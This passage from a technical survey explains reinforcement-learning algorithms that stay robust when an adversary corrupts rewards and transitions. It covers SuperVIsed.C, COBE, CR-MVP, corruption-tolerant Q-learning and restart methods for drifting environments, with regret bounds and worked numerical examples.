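Optimistic algorithms rely on a small number of early observations. Suppose that in the two-step example x gives a reward of 1 and y gives 0, so left earns 0.8 on average and right earns 0.2. The learner plays a million episodes, and after n tries of an action its confidence interval extends √(ln K/n) to either side of the average reward. An optimistic learner picks the action with the higher upper end. The adversary corrupts only the episodes in which the learner goes left, sending it to y each time. After about 350 such episodes, the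 upper end for left falls below 0.2. The upper end for right stays above 0.2 with high probability, so the learner stops going left. It loses 0.6 on average in almost every remaining episode, or about 600,000 in total.

Action elimination, another standard bandit method, tries all remaining actions equally often and permanently discards an action once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. A learner using it is even easier to fool. If the adversary sends the learner to y after every left and to x after every right, the intervals separate after 56 tries of each action, and the learner discards left, the better action, after 112 corrupted episodes.

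In MDPs, elimination also fails without any corruption. Lykouris and colleagues prove this with a simpler combination lock, in which the states keep fixed names. The lock is a chain of H states with A actions each, where action 1 leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end. The only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in the last state. A second MDP is identical but lacks this reward, so every action in it is optimal and a learner with valid confidence intervals can't discard any. The learner can't distinguish the two MDPs until it has played action 1 at all H steps of an episode, so until then it must keep every action in the lock too. If it chooses uniformly among them, it plays the right sequence with probability A^(−H) per episode, and its expected regret over K episodes is at least K/8 for any K up to A^H/4. With 2 actions and 20 steps, that limit is about 262,000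 episodes.

Optimistic algorithms handle this lock well, because their bonuses draw the learner towards parts of the chain it hasn't explored. In a bandit problem, uniform elimination is also safe, because it tries each remaining action with probability at least 1/A. The difficulty arises only when the learner needs a long series of correct actions to reach a state.

Mirror descent works in bandit problems even when rewards are corrupted, but in MDPs it requires a fixed transition function. When Lykouris and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew how to make it work with corrupted observations of the transitions.

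### Layers of learners in the bandit problem

The new algorithm extends one from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018). The earlier algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of action elimination in parallel, where T is the number of rounds. In each round it selects copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and adds the small leftover probability to copy 1. Only the selected copy acts and learns from the result.

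If the adversary corrupts 100 rounds, copy 7, which is used in about one round in 128, receives 0.8 corrupted rewards on average. Its confidence intervals are widened slightly, by a term of order log T/n, to allow for a few more. Copies 1 to 6 learn faster, but the adversary may mislead them. To limit the damage, when one copy discards an action, all faster copies discard it too. If the selected copy has no actions left, the learner picks an action from the fastest copy that still has some.

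Suppose an inferior action earns g less than the best one. Copy 7 needs about 1/g² tries to discard it, which take about C/g² rounds. Even if the faster copies choose the inferior action in all of those rounds, the learner loses only about C/g, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. The learner doesn't need to know C, because for any C one of the copies is slow enough.

The bandit paper also proves that if an algorithm has logarithmic regret on clean data, its regret must grow linearly with C. Such an algorithm seldom tries actions that look inferior, so it goes through long stretches in which it almost never tries them. An adversary can make the best action look inferior by corrupting every round before one of these stretches. The learner then almost never plays the best action during that stretch.

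### Switching learners during an episode

In the MDP algorithm, SuperVIsed.C, the copies are called base learners. There are about log₂ T of them, where T = HK is now the number of steps. Each runs a modified version of upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI), an optimistic algorithm by Azar and colleagues (2017) that uses bonuses. The least robust learner that can be trusted is ℓ*, the first with 2^ℓ ≥ C, but the algorithm doesn't need to identify it.

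Simply replacing elimination with UCBVI in the bandit algorithm wouldn't work. Suppose corruption has led base learner 1 to rank left as the best first action, while learner 7 correctly ranks right first. Learner 7 stops trying left once its upper bound for left falls below its upper bound for right. It can rule left out only once its upper bound for left falls below its *lower* bound for right, which takes more data than it would collect. If each learner played whole episodes, learner 7 would also rarely reach the states that learner 1 visits after going left. It couldn't estimate those states' values, so it couldn't correct learner 1's mistakes there. Lykouris and colleagues call this problem trajectory mismatch.

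The algorithm lets a more robust learner take over partway through an episode, and it uses both the pooled data from all learners and each learner's own data. Each episode has four stages.

1. Starting with the most robust base learner and working down, each learner computes upper and lower bounds on the optimal Q-values. It considers only the actions in its active set, which it receives from the next more robust learner. The most robust learner starts with all actions.
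2. In each state and at each step, the learner removes the actions whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. It passes the remaining actions on as the active set of the next learner down. These removals apply only to the current episode.
3. Learner 1 takes control at the start. Before each action, control passes from the current learner ℓ to a more robust learner n with probability 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH). The learner in control takes the active action with the highest upper bound.
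4. At the end, the data from the whole episode go to the learner that was in control at the last step.

The active sets are nested, so a fragile learner can never take an action that a more robust one has ruled out, and the supervision in the algorithm's name refers to this constraint.

The switching probabilities are small enough that learner ℓ receives the data from at most about one episode in 2^ℓ, so the data of each learner from ℓ* upwards contains at most one corrupted episode in expectation. They also let ℓ* take over at any step, in the states that the fragile learners reach. Control never returns to a less robust learner. The chance of another switch is at most 1/(4H) per step, so with probability at least 3/4 a learner that takes over keeps control until the end of the episode and observes the results of its own policy from that state onwards.

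### Local and global data

A base learner's own data (the local data) contain little corruption but come from few episodes. The data from all episodes (the global data) are plentiful but may include all C corrupted episodes. Each base learner estimates the rewards and transitions from both. For a state-action pair with N visits in the data concerned, the bonuses are

- local: 2H·√(2L/N) + 2H²·ln(16ℓ²/δ)/N,
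- global: 2H·√(2L/N) + 2^ℓ·H²/N,

where L is a logarithmic factor that differs slightly between the two, δ is the tolerated probability of error, and H is the maximum for either bonus.

The first term is the usual allowance for chance, and the second is for corruption. One corrupted observation can change the estimated value of a pair by at most H/N. The C corrupted episodes contain at most CH observations, so together they can change the estimate by at most CH²/N. The global allowance covers this change for every learner with 2^ℓ ≥ C. The local allowance can be much smaller because each of those learners is likely to have only a logarithmic number of corrupted episodes in its own data.

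Both estimates therefore give valid bounds for ℓ* and all more robust learners. Each learner uses the smaller of the two upper bounds and the larger of the two lower bounds. If learner 1 keeps taking a bad action, the action's global count rises, and ℓ* can eventually rule the action out even though ℓ* seldom tries it.

For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the corruption allowance in learner 7's global bonus exceeds the allowance for sampling error only during about the first 4,300 visits to a state-action pair.

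### The regret bounds

With high probability, the regret of SuperVIsed.C is

(C+1) · Õ( min{ √(SAT), GapComplexity } + AS(C+S) ) · poly(H),

where poly(H) stands for a fixed power of H. In the detailed theorem, the worst-case leading term is CH³·√(SAT), or CH^(7/2)·√(SAK). If the transition function could differ between steps, one would have to count each state once per step, and the term would become CH⁴·√(SAK). For constant C, the dependence on S, A and K is the best possible even without an adversary. The bound is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than √T.

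GapComplexity measures how easily the learner can tell good actions from bad ones in the nominal MDP. Let gap(s,a) be the smallest gap between action a and the best action in state s over all steps, gap_min the smallest positive gap, and Z the set of pairs (s,a) that are optimal at one or more steps. Then

GapComplexity = Σ_{(s,a) not in Z} H/gap(s,a) + H²·|Z|/gap_min.

Suppose there are 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, each state has one action that is always best, and every other action has a gap of 0.1. The 40 inferior state-action pairs contribute 40 × 10/0.1 = 4,000 and the 10 optimal ones contribute 100 × 10/0.1 = 10,000, for a total of 14,000. If one of the gaps is 0.001, the total rises to about a million, because the smallest gap determines the contribution of all the optimal pairs. GapComplexity can also be as low as H²SA when one wrong action loses the whole reward, as in the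 combination lock.

Unlike √(SAT), GapComplexity doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so for constant C the regret grows only like a power of log K. In the example with equal gaps, √(SAT) is about 22,000 after a million episodes and 220,000 after a hundred million. The detailed theorem multiplies GapComplexity by one more factor of H than it does √(SAT), so, ignoring logarithms, the gap-dependent term becomes the smaller of the two after about 39 million episodes.

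The algorithm also works for linear MDPs with d features. It fits the model by regression instead of counting visits, and it uses different bonuses, but the schedule and the active sets stay the same. Its regret is

(C+1) · √(dT) · Õ( C + √A + d ) · poly(H).

The √A factor appears because the proof has to cover the value functions for all 2^A possible sets of active actions, and the logarithm of that number grows with A. For constant C and A below about d², the rate is d^(3/2)·√T, which matched the best known rate for uncorrupted linear MDPs at the time. But the bound grows with C²·√T, so it is sublinear only when C grows more slowly than T^(1/4).

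### Why C multiplies the main term

In the usual analysis of an optimistic algorithm, the regret of an episode is at most the sum of the estimation errors along the learner's path. Each visit to a state-action pair reduces the error there, so the total stays small.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to SuperVIsed.C, because a fragile learner may take any action that ℓ* hasn't ruled out. ℓ* computes its bounds for such an action as if its own policy controlled the rest of the episode. The proof therefore also has to count errors along hypothetical paths, which follow the actual policy up to some step and the policy of ℓ* afterwards. These errors shrink only if the learner sometimes follows those paths.

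It does so whenever ℓ* takes over, which happens at a given step with probability about 1/(CH), ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner might therefore visit a pair CH times less often than the hypothetical paths would, and the regret bound grows by the same factor. More frequent takeovers would reduce this factor, but ℓ* would then also collect more corrupted episodes.

The factor C also multiplies the global corruption allowances, which add up to about CH²SA over all visits to all pairs. This leads to a term of order C²SA in the regret bound.

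In bandit problems, by contrast, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) had already made the dependence on C a separate additive term. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) later refined this dependence for the gap-dependent bound in MDPs, but its algorithm is computationally inefficient.

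### A simpler algorithm with a fixed allowance

Lykouris and colleagues also analyse a much simpler method. A single copy of UCBVI uses all the data and adds c̄H²/N to its bonus, where c̄ is a number that the learner chooses in advance. As long as C is at most c̄, the regret is of order

poly(H) · ( min{ √(SAT), GapComplexity } + S²A + c̄SA ),

ignoring logarithms. The corruption allowance is now a separate term and doesn't multiply the others, because the optimistic policy controls every episode from start to finish and there are no hypothetical paths to account for.

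The learner doesn't need to know C to use this method. If it sets c̄ = √(T/(SA)), the last term equals √(SAT), so it gets the usual √K rate whenever C is at most c̄. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, this allows up to 447 corrupted episodes. SuperVIsed.C has a worst-case bound of order C·√(SAT) in the same range, so the simple algorithm is better if only the worst case matters.

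It gives up the gap-dependent bound. With an allowance of √(T/(SA)), the last term grows like √T even without corruption. To keep the regret logarithmic, the learner would have to limit c̄ to about ln T, which is 16 in this example, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the adversary corrupted more episodes than that. SuperVIsed.C has logarithmic regret for constant C without a limit set in advance, and its bound increases gradually with the actual amount of corruption.

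For linear MDPs, the simple algorithm has regret of order d^(3/2)·√T + c̄·√(dT), ignoring powers of H. A large allowance c̄ weakens this bound considerably because it multiplies √T. With c̄ = T^(1/4), the bound is of order T^(3/4) however small C is, while SuperVIsed.C achieves √T for constant C. The bound for SuperVIsed.C has the better rate in T only if C grows more slowly than T^(1/8), because it includes a term of order C²·√(dT). Lykouris and colleagues claim an advantage whenever C is below T^(1/4) by some power of T, but their comparison leaves out this term, which appears in their theorem.

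## Corrupted episodes: paying only once for each corruption

The regret bound of SuperVIsed.C contains the product C·√K. In 2021, two papers replaced this product with a sum. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson) proves a bound of order √K + C², and *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert) proves one of order √K + C. Neither algorithm needs to know C in advance. Both papers write T for the number of episodes, which is K here. The table gives the rates for a million episodes, without constants, logarithms or factors of S, A and H.

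| Rate | C = 500 | C = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1+C)·√K + C² (Lykouris and colleagues) | 751,000 | 6,001,000 |
| √K + C² (Chen and colleagues) | 251,000 | 4,001,000 |
| √K + C (Wei and colleagues) | 1,500 | 3,000 |

No learner can lose more than a million on this scale, so at C = 2,000 only the rate of Wei and colleagues is still informative. At C = 500 the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the simple algorithm from the previous section, with its allowance fixed at √K = 1,000, already has a rate of about 2,000. But its guarantee holds only up to C = 1,000, and the newer work matters most above that level.

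### Estimating every policy at once

Chen and colleagues treat each deterministic policy as one option in a bandit problem and build on BARBAR, the bandit algorithm of Gupta, Koren and Talwar. BARBAR never discards an option for good. It works in epochs, each about four times as long as the one before. In each epoch, it tries an option about 1/g² times, at random times, where g is the estimated gap between that option's average reward and the best option's. If an epoch has N episodes and its corruption totals C_m, every option's average reward is off by about C_m/N. A corruption of 500 in an epoch of 1,000 episodes shifts the estimates by 0.5, enough to make the best option look bad. The same amount in an epoch of 64,000 episodes shifts them by less than 0.01, so the learner recovers.

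An MDP has far too many policies to try each one separately. Chen and colleagues use reward-free exploration, which gathers data good enough to evaluate any policy. Their subroutine, EstAll, goes through a list of policies as follows.

1. For every state-action pair, the learner keeps a pile of recorded outcomes, each consisting of a reward and a next state.
2. It simulates F episodes of a policy from these records. In each state it looks up the policy's action and takes the next unused outcome from that pile.
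3. If a pile runs out too often, the learner plays the policy in the real environment 6F times and adds the results to the piles.
4. It estimates the policy's value by the average reward of the simulated episodes.

Every use of step 3 roughly doubles the pile that ran out. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and an accuracy of 0.01, the learner therefore plays at most about 950 of the 8 × 10⁶⁹ policies. It still has to simulate all the others, which are too many for a real computer.

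The learner groups policies with similar estimated gaps and runs EstAll on each group, with less accuracy for groups that look worse. If EstAll needs more episodes than it would in an uncorrupted environment, the adversary must have changed the transitions, so the learner discards the data and repeats the epoch. The C² term comes from these repeats. An adversary can distort the estimates in one epoch without triggering a repeat, then force many repeats of the next epoch. The learner uses the same distorted estimates to pick policies in every repeat, so corruption increases both the loss per repeat and the number of repeats.

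Chen and colleagues measure changes to rewards (C^r) and transitions (C^p) separately. Their corruption terms, without logarithms, are

S²A²H²·C^p + SA·C^r + (C^p)²/H + C^p·C^r/H².

If the adversary changes only rewards, the regret is linear in C^r, so the squared term comes from corrupted transitions. The factor in front of √K is also large, at S²A^(3/2)H²·min{√H, √(SA)}. In the problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the √K term alone exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 1.25 billion episodes.

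### How much the adversary sees

*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) considers a stronger adversary, who sees each action before deciding whether to falsify the reward and the next state. Suppose the learner knows C and faces a bandit problem with A actions. The adversary can hide the best action by reporting a low reward the first C times the learner tries it. A learner that tries some action fewer than C times can't rule out that this action is the best, and risks losing a constant amount in almost every episode. To be safe, it has to try every action C times, which leads to regret of order CA. In an MDP, the corresponding lower bound is CSA.

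Their algorithm, CR-MVP, adds about C/n to the exploration bonus of a pair with n visits. When the rewards of an episode add up to at most 1, its regret is of order

√(SAK) + S²A + CSA,

up to logarithms. A linear price for corruption is therefore both achievable and necessary when the learner knows C.

It isn't achievable against this adversary when C is unknown. A learner with regret √K on clean data tries an action that looks clearly inferior only about √K times. If that action is actually the best, the adversary can hide this by corrupting only those tries, and the regret becomes linear in K. Wu and colleagues show that a bound of the form √K + K^α·C^β can hold for all C and K only if α + β/2 ≥ 1. For C to appear in a term without K, α must be zero, so β must be at least 2.

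Chen and colleagues have a second algorithm for this stronger adversary. It eliminates policies permanently but uses confidence intervals wide enough to tolerate corruption of about √(HK). Its regret is of order √K + C², which is the best possible additive rate in its dependence on K and C. Wei and colleagues' rate, which is linear in C, is consistent with this because their adversary must choose the corruption before seeing what the learner does in the current episode.

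Regret that grows only linearly in the corruption C is also useful without an adversary. In a block MDP, a small number of hidden states generate the complicated observations that the learner sees, such as camera images. Suppose the learner trains a decoder that misreads the hidden state with probability ε, which takes about 1/ε steps. Wu and colleagues treat every misreading as a corruption, so C is about εHK. Up to factors of S, A and H, the total regret is 1/ε + εK + √K, which is √K when ε = 1/√K. If the regret grew with C² instead, the best choice of ε would give K^(2/3).

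### Running several guesses at once

The simple algorithm from the previous section needs a guess of C in advance. Wei and colleagues' procedure, COBE, runs copies of that algorithm with different guesses and compares how much reward they collect, a method called model selection. They scale the rewards so that an episode earns at most 1.

1. The learner starts with a lowest guess, 2^k, of about √K. Smaller guesses wouldn't improve the worst-case rate.
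2. It creates copies with guesses 2^k, 2^(k+1), 2^(k+2) and so on. It will use them with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
3. It sets each copy's allowance to roughly the guess times the probability of using that copy, plus a logarithmic term.
4. Before each episode it draws a copy at random. That copy plays the whole episode, and only that copy learns from it.
5. After each episode it divides each copy's total reward by the probability of using the copy. This estimates what the copy would have earned by playing every episode.
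6. If a copy with a low guess has earned less than a copy with a higher guess, by more than chance and the two allowances can explain, the lowest guess must be too low. The learner drops it and starts again from step 2 with 2^(k+1).

Suppose there are a million episodes and C = 2,000. The guesses are 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, and each allowance is about 512. The copy with guess 2,048 plays a quarter of the episodes, so it receives about 500 units of corruption, which is within its allowance. The copy with guess 1,024 plays half the episodes and receives about 1,000 units, so the adversary may mislead it.

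Suppose this happens, and after 100,000 episodes the misled copy has averaged 0.5 per episode and its neighbour 0.6. The scaled totals are 50,000 and 60,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the misled copy's permitted regret accounts for a difference of (√50,000 + 512)/0.5 ≈ 1,470, and chance and corruption in the neighbour's data account for another √(100,000/0.25) + 512/0.25 ≈ 2,680. The observed difference of 10,000 exceeds their sum, so the learner drops the guess of 1,024.

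If the test never fires, every copy has earned nearly as much as one with a valid guess, so a misled copy can't have done much damage. If it does fire, C is larger than the lowest guess, with high probability. The guesses double, so all the ones the learner drops add up to less than 2C. That is how corruption ends up in the bound only once. The full bound is of order

poly(H) · ( √(SAK) + S²A + SA·C ),

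and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Wei and colleagues describe it as matching the lower bound of Wu and colleagues. It does match in K and C, but the lower-bound argument for the factor SA needs an adversary who sees the learner's actions.

The draw in step 4 must be random because an adversary who knew which copy would play next could aim all its corruption at it and exceed that copy's small allowance. Earlier model-selection methods picked copies by a deterministic rule, so they had to give each copy an allowance for all of C.

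Wei and colleagues also obtain a gap-dependent rate, min{1/g, √K} + C, where g is now the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. They use a different method for this, because comparing algorithms as above generally adds a √K term to the regret. A short run of the procedure above first picks out a candidate, the policy that the copy with the lowest guess plays most. The learner then mostly plays this candidate and occasionally runs an algorithm restricted to all other policies, to check that none of them does better. If the check fails, the learner returns to the search. The bound requires a single best policy, and 1/g can be much larger than the GapComplexity of Lykouris and colleagues. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a bound can use the smaller measure and still depend linearly on C.

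### Charging only for changed transitions

Costs that change in every episode count as heavy corruption in these models, even though algorithms for adversarial costs handle them with √K regret. In the two-step example, the cost alternates between x and y. The closest fixed cost function assigns 0.5 to both, so every episode differs from it by 0.5. After a million episodes, C is 500,000, and the bound of Wei and colleagues is roughly the same.

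*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) allows arbitrary costs under bandit feedback, and its regret bound has an extra term only for changes in the transitions. That term depends on C^p, the sum over all episodes and steps of the largest difference, at any state-action pair, between the actual transitions and the best-fitting fixed transition function. In the alternating example, C^p is zero, so the rate is √K = 1,000.

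They modify UOB-REPS because, in a corrupted episode, the true probability of visiting a state can be far above the upper occupancy bound u. Suppose u is 0.01 for a state whose cost is 1, and the adversary sends the learner there with certainty. The learner then records a cost of 100. If the best fixed policy visits that state often, the learner wrongly concludes that the policy has a high cost.

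A bonus can cancel the error because, as in the dilated-bonus method, it replaces the comparator's visits with the learner's in the regret bound. The bonus would have to be about C_k^p/u(s), where C_k^p is the corruption in episode k, which the learner doesn't know. But one episode can account for at most 2H of the total corruption C^p, so the total is enough to fully corrupt only C^p/(2H) episodes. The learner sorts the values of u(s) into ranges, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2 and so on. It applies a bonus of 4H/u(s) the first C^p/(2H) times that u(s) falls into a given range, and none after that. With C^p = 2,000 and H = 10 steps, this means 100 bonuses per range. Individual bonuses can be far from the size required in their episodes, but their total is sufficient. The learner seldom visits states where u is small, so its expected bonuses add up to only about C^p per state, up to logarithmic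 factors.

The inflated estimates also increase the noise term in mirror descent. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues control it by replacing relative entropy with a penalty based on −log q, the log-barrier, which reacts less to large estimates for rarely visited pairs. In the present notation their bound is of order

H²S√(AK) + H⁵S⁴A·(1 + C^p),

ignoring logarithms. Its leading term equals that of UOB-REPS. The factor on C^p, however, is 5 billion for 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, so for this problem the bound is informative only after more than 500 million episodes, even without corruption.

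This version requires C^p as an input. To avoid this, a master algorithm chooses among copies with different guesses of C^p and adjusts their probabilities as it learns. A copy whose probability falls receives less data, which ordinary regret bounds don't cover. The solution is to split each copy into several instances, one for each range of probabilities, and to pass data on at a constant rate within each range. An instance that receives an eighth of the data also receives about an eighth of the corruption, so it can use a smaller allowance. The final rate is again √K + C^p. There is also a best-of-both-worlds version, but only for known C^p.

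### What C counts, and what the learner is compared with

| Work | What C adds up | Which changes count | Is C known? | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Corrupted episodes | Rewards and transitions together | No | Best policy for each episode's actual MDP |
| Chen and colleagues | Magnitudes | Rewards and transitions separately | No | Best policy in the nominal MDP |
| Wu and colleagues | Corrupted steps | Rewards and transitions together | Yes, for the linear rate | Best policy in the nominal MDP |
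| Wei and colleagues | Magnitudes | Rewards and transitions together | No | Best policy in the nominal MDP |
| Jin, Rouyer and colleagues | Magnitudes | Transitions only | No, except for the best-of-both-worlds bound | Best fixed policy in the MDPs that occurred |

The definitions can give very different numbers. If an adversary changes every reward by 0.001 in a million episodes of 10 steps, a million episodes are corrupted, but the summed magnitude is 10,000. Summed magnitudes also cover a model that is slightly wrong in every episode, and Wei and colleagues note that their bounds apply to this case. The definition can be ambiguous even within a single work, as Wu and colleagues count corrupted time steps in their conference slides but refer to corrupted episodes in the published abstract.

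The nominal benchmark is appropriate when the corrupted data are false. A shop whose click records include fake clicks wants recommendations that suit its real customers, so how a policy would have scored with the fakes doesn't matter. Wu and colleagues model this case with an adversary that alters what the learner observes but leaves the real state and reward unchanged.

When the changes are real, the benchmark of Jin, Rouyer and colleagues makes more sense. A delivery company pays the fuel price of the day, however unusual, and wants to know whether another fixed policy would have cost less in total. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues calculate that their regret differs from the nominal regret by at most order C^p + C^r, where C^r now measures changes in the costs. Their guarantee therefore implies a nominal regret of √K + C^p + C^r, but converting a nominal guarantee into one for their regret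 can give a linear bound when only the costs change. Chen and colleagues call their regret definition the same as that of Lykouris and colleagues, but the older benchmark is chosen with knowledge of each episode's actual MDP.

### Corruption with function approximation

In linear MDPs, widening the confidence intervals isn't enough to make the added regret grow only linearly with the amount of corruption. Wei and colleagues show why with a small regression problem. Each action is a number a with reward w·a, where w = 1 but the learner doesn't know w. In the first C rounds, the options are 1 and −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward. In later rounds, the options are ε and −ε, and the rewards are correct.

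Least squares weights each observation by a², so the C false observations outweigh C/ε² correct ones. If ε = √(C/K), the estimate of w stays negative through the last round. The learner keeps choosing −ε and loses 2ε per round, for a total of about 2√(CK). Widening the confidence intervals doesn't help, because the two options are equally uncertain. With a million rounds and C = 500, the loss is about 45,000, compared with √K + C = 1,500.

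For linear MDPs, COBE with a least-squares method has regret of order √((1+C)K). Wei and colleagues also reach √K + C, but only with a computationally inefficient base algorithm. For the broader class of problems with low Bellman-eluder dimension, they prove √((1+C)K) and leave open whether √K + C is achievable.

Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, instead give less weight to observations made where the learner is most uncertain, since these are the most vulnerable to corruption. In the regression example, the early observations would count for less. The learner is given the rewards and estimates the corrupted transitions by weighted maximum likelihood, choosing models that make the observed next states probable. It then acts on an optimistic model among the plausible ones.

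Some dependence on the number of features d is unavoidable against an adversary who sees the actions. A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA features, one for each state-action pair, so the lower bound of Wu and colleagues becomes order dC. If an episode's rewards can add up to H instead of 1, the bound becomes order HdC.

### Offline data and a corrupted fraction

In offline learning, the learner receives a fixed data set and can't test its conclusions in the environment. Ye and colleagues therefore replace optimism with pessimism and plan for an unfavourable model among those that fit the weighted data. For linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues cite a result by Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues that an offline learner with K samples, C of them corrupted, can find a policy within order 1/√K + C/K of the optimum if the data cover the environment widely. Multiplying this gap by K gives the familiar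 √K + C, but online learners can't assume such coverage because they have to reach the informative states themselves.

Other work fixes the fraction of the data that is corrupted, ε, instead of the total corruption. More data then doesn't remove the error, because the corruption grows with the sample. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues (2021) let an adaptive adversary alter rewards and transitions at every step in up to a fraction ε of the episodes. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a policy closer to the optimum than order ε. Unmodified natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves the policy in small steps, reaches order √ε if the changes to the rewards are bounded. For ε = 1%, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1, up to constants. With C = εK, they correspond to regret of C and √(CK).

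### Q-learning with corrupted rewards

Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, meaning it corrects each value estimate using the estimate for the next state. It usually runs on one long trajectory without episodes and weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) study the case where each observed reward has probability ε < 1/2 of being replaced by an arbitrary number. The transitions are not corrupted, and the genuine rewards may be heavy-tailed with finite variance. A fixed policy chooses the actions, so the paper bounds the error of the final Q-values instead of regret.

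At each step, the algorithm does the following.

1. It adds the observed reward to the history of the current state-action pair.
2. It computes a trimmed mean. Half of the history determines the cut-offs for extreme values, and the learner averages the rewards in the other half that lie between them.
3. It replaces this mean with zero during an initial period, and later whenever the mean exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time.
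4. It updates Q(s,a) to (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·( r̃ + γ·max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ), where r̃ is the result of step 3 and α is the step size.

The threshold is necessary because the trimmed mean is reliable only with high probability, and a single unbounded error could otherwise spread through the whole table of Q-values. After the initial period, the threshold almost never rejects an estimate. Maity and Mitra also give a version that doesn't need bounds on the genuine rewards. Its threshold includes a multiple of t^p, which eventually exceeds any constant.

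After T steps, the error is of order 1/√T + √ε, ignoring other factors. To see where √ε comes from, suppose ε is 1% and a state-action pair yields 10 in one percent of visits and 0 otherwise. The genuine reward could always be 0, with an adversary inserting the tens. The pair could also genuinely yield 10 one percent of the time, with an adversary whose corrupted rewards follow the same distribution. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases, but the mean genuine reward is 0 in the first and 0.1, which is √ε, in the second, where the variance is about 1. If the learner can stay at this pair forever and γ is 0.9, the Q-values are 0 and 1. Maity and Mitra prove a general lower bound of order σ√ε/(1−γ), where σ² bounds the variance of the rewards. When the genuine rewards have no noise, σ is zero, and the median of the observations recovers them exactly.

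The upper bound on the corruption error also contains 1/λ, where λ is the frequency of the least-visited state-action pair. The lower bound doesn't contain this term because it assumes a learner that observes every pair at every step. With 50 equally frequent pairs, γ = 0.9, and mean rewards and variances of at most 1, a corruption rate ε of 1% gives an error bound of 50, ignoring constants, although no Q-value can exceed 10. The corruption term falls below 10 only when ε is less than 0.04%. The algorithm also requires λ and an upper bound on ε as inputs, and Maity and Mitra leave removing this requirement to future work.

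## Rewards and dynamics that change within a budget

The bounds for corrupted episodes assume that one MDP, or at least one transition function, fits most of the data. But customer demand, road traffic and the behaviour of other learners can drift without returning to their earlier patterns. A learner can keep its dynamic regret sublinear if the total drift is limited, but the regret usually grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K. To reach this rate, the learner has to discard old data at the right pace. Much of the research since 2020 is about finding that pace without knowing how fast the environment changes.

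### The variation budget

Write r_h^k(s,a) and p_h^k(s′|s,a) for the expected rewards and the transition probabilities of episode k. Mao and colleagues measure their changes separately:

Δ_r = Σ_{k<K} Σ_h max_{s,a} | r_h^k(s,a) − r_h^{k+1}(s,a) |

Δ_p = Σ_{k<K} Σ_h max_{s,a} Σ_s′ | p_h^k(s′|s,a) − p_h^{k+1}(s′|s,a) |

The variation budget is Δ = Δ_r + Δ_p, where Δ_r measures changes in the rewards and Δ_p measures changes in the dynamics. Each change is measured by its maximum over state-action pairs, so changing one pair uses as much of the budget as changing all pairs at that step by the same amount. The budget limits only changes between episodes, so the rewards and dynamics can differ arbitrarily between steps of a single episode.

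Suppose that in the two-step example x gives a reward of 1 and y gives 0, and the two rewards swap once, halfway through the run. This swap uses a budget of 1. If the effects of left and right swap instead, every probability changes by 0.6, which uses a budget of 1.2. In both cases, as in the alternating example, a learner can have zero static regret and a dynamic regret of 0.3K, even though the environment changes only once, so static regret is too weak a measure here. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) rejects static regret for the same reason and sets a similar budget for changes in the functions that describe how a physical system moves.

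### Restarting Q-learning

An ordinary optimistic algorithm can have linear dynamic regret when the environment drifts, because old observations outweigh new ones. RestartQ-UCB, by Mao and colleagues, deletes everything it has learned at regular intervals. It is model-free, meaning it estimates Q-values directly without keeping a table of transition probabilities, so it stores about HSA numbers instead of about HS²A.

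The learner divides the K episodes into E epochs of equal length. In each epoch it does the following.

1. It sets every Q_h(s,a) to H − h + 1, the largest reward that can remain from step h onwards, and resets all counters.
2. At each step it takes the action with the highest Q-value in the current state.
3. For the combination (s,a,h) that it has just visited, it records the reward and its current estimate of the next state's value, V_{h+1}(s′).
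4. After a certain number of visits to the same combination, called a stage, it updates Q_h(s,a) to the smaller of its old value and r̄ + v̄ + b + 2b_Δ. Here r̄ and v̄ are the stage's average recorded reward and next value. It then sets V_h(s) to the highest Q-value in s and begins a new stage.

The first stage lasts H visits, and each later stage is about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. For H = 10, the stages have 10, 11, 12 visits and so on. Each update uses only data from the stage that has just ended, because the values the learner recorded earlier came from cruder estimates.

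The bonus b is the usual allowance for sampling error, (H+1)·√(ln(2/δ)/n) after a stage of n visits, where δ is the tolerated probability of error. The second bonus, b_Δ, covers drift and equals the change in rewards during the current epoch plus H times the change in transitions, both measured as in the budget. Mao and colleagues prove that no optimal Q-value changes by more than b_Δ within an epoch. Changes in rewards affect Q-values directly, but changes in transitions are multiplied by H because they move probability between states whose values can differ by up to H. Adding b_Δ keeps the estimated Q-values above the optimal ones, or equal to them, even when the data are slightly out of date.

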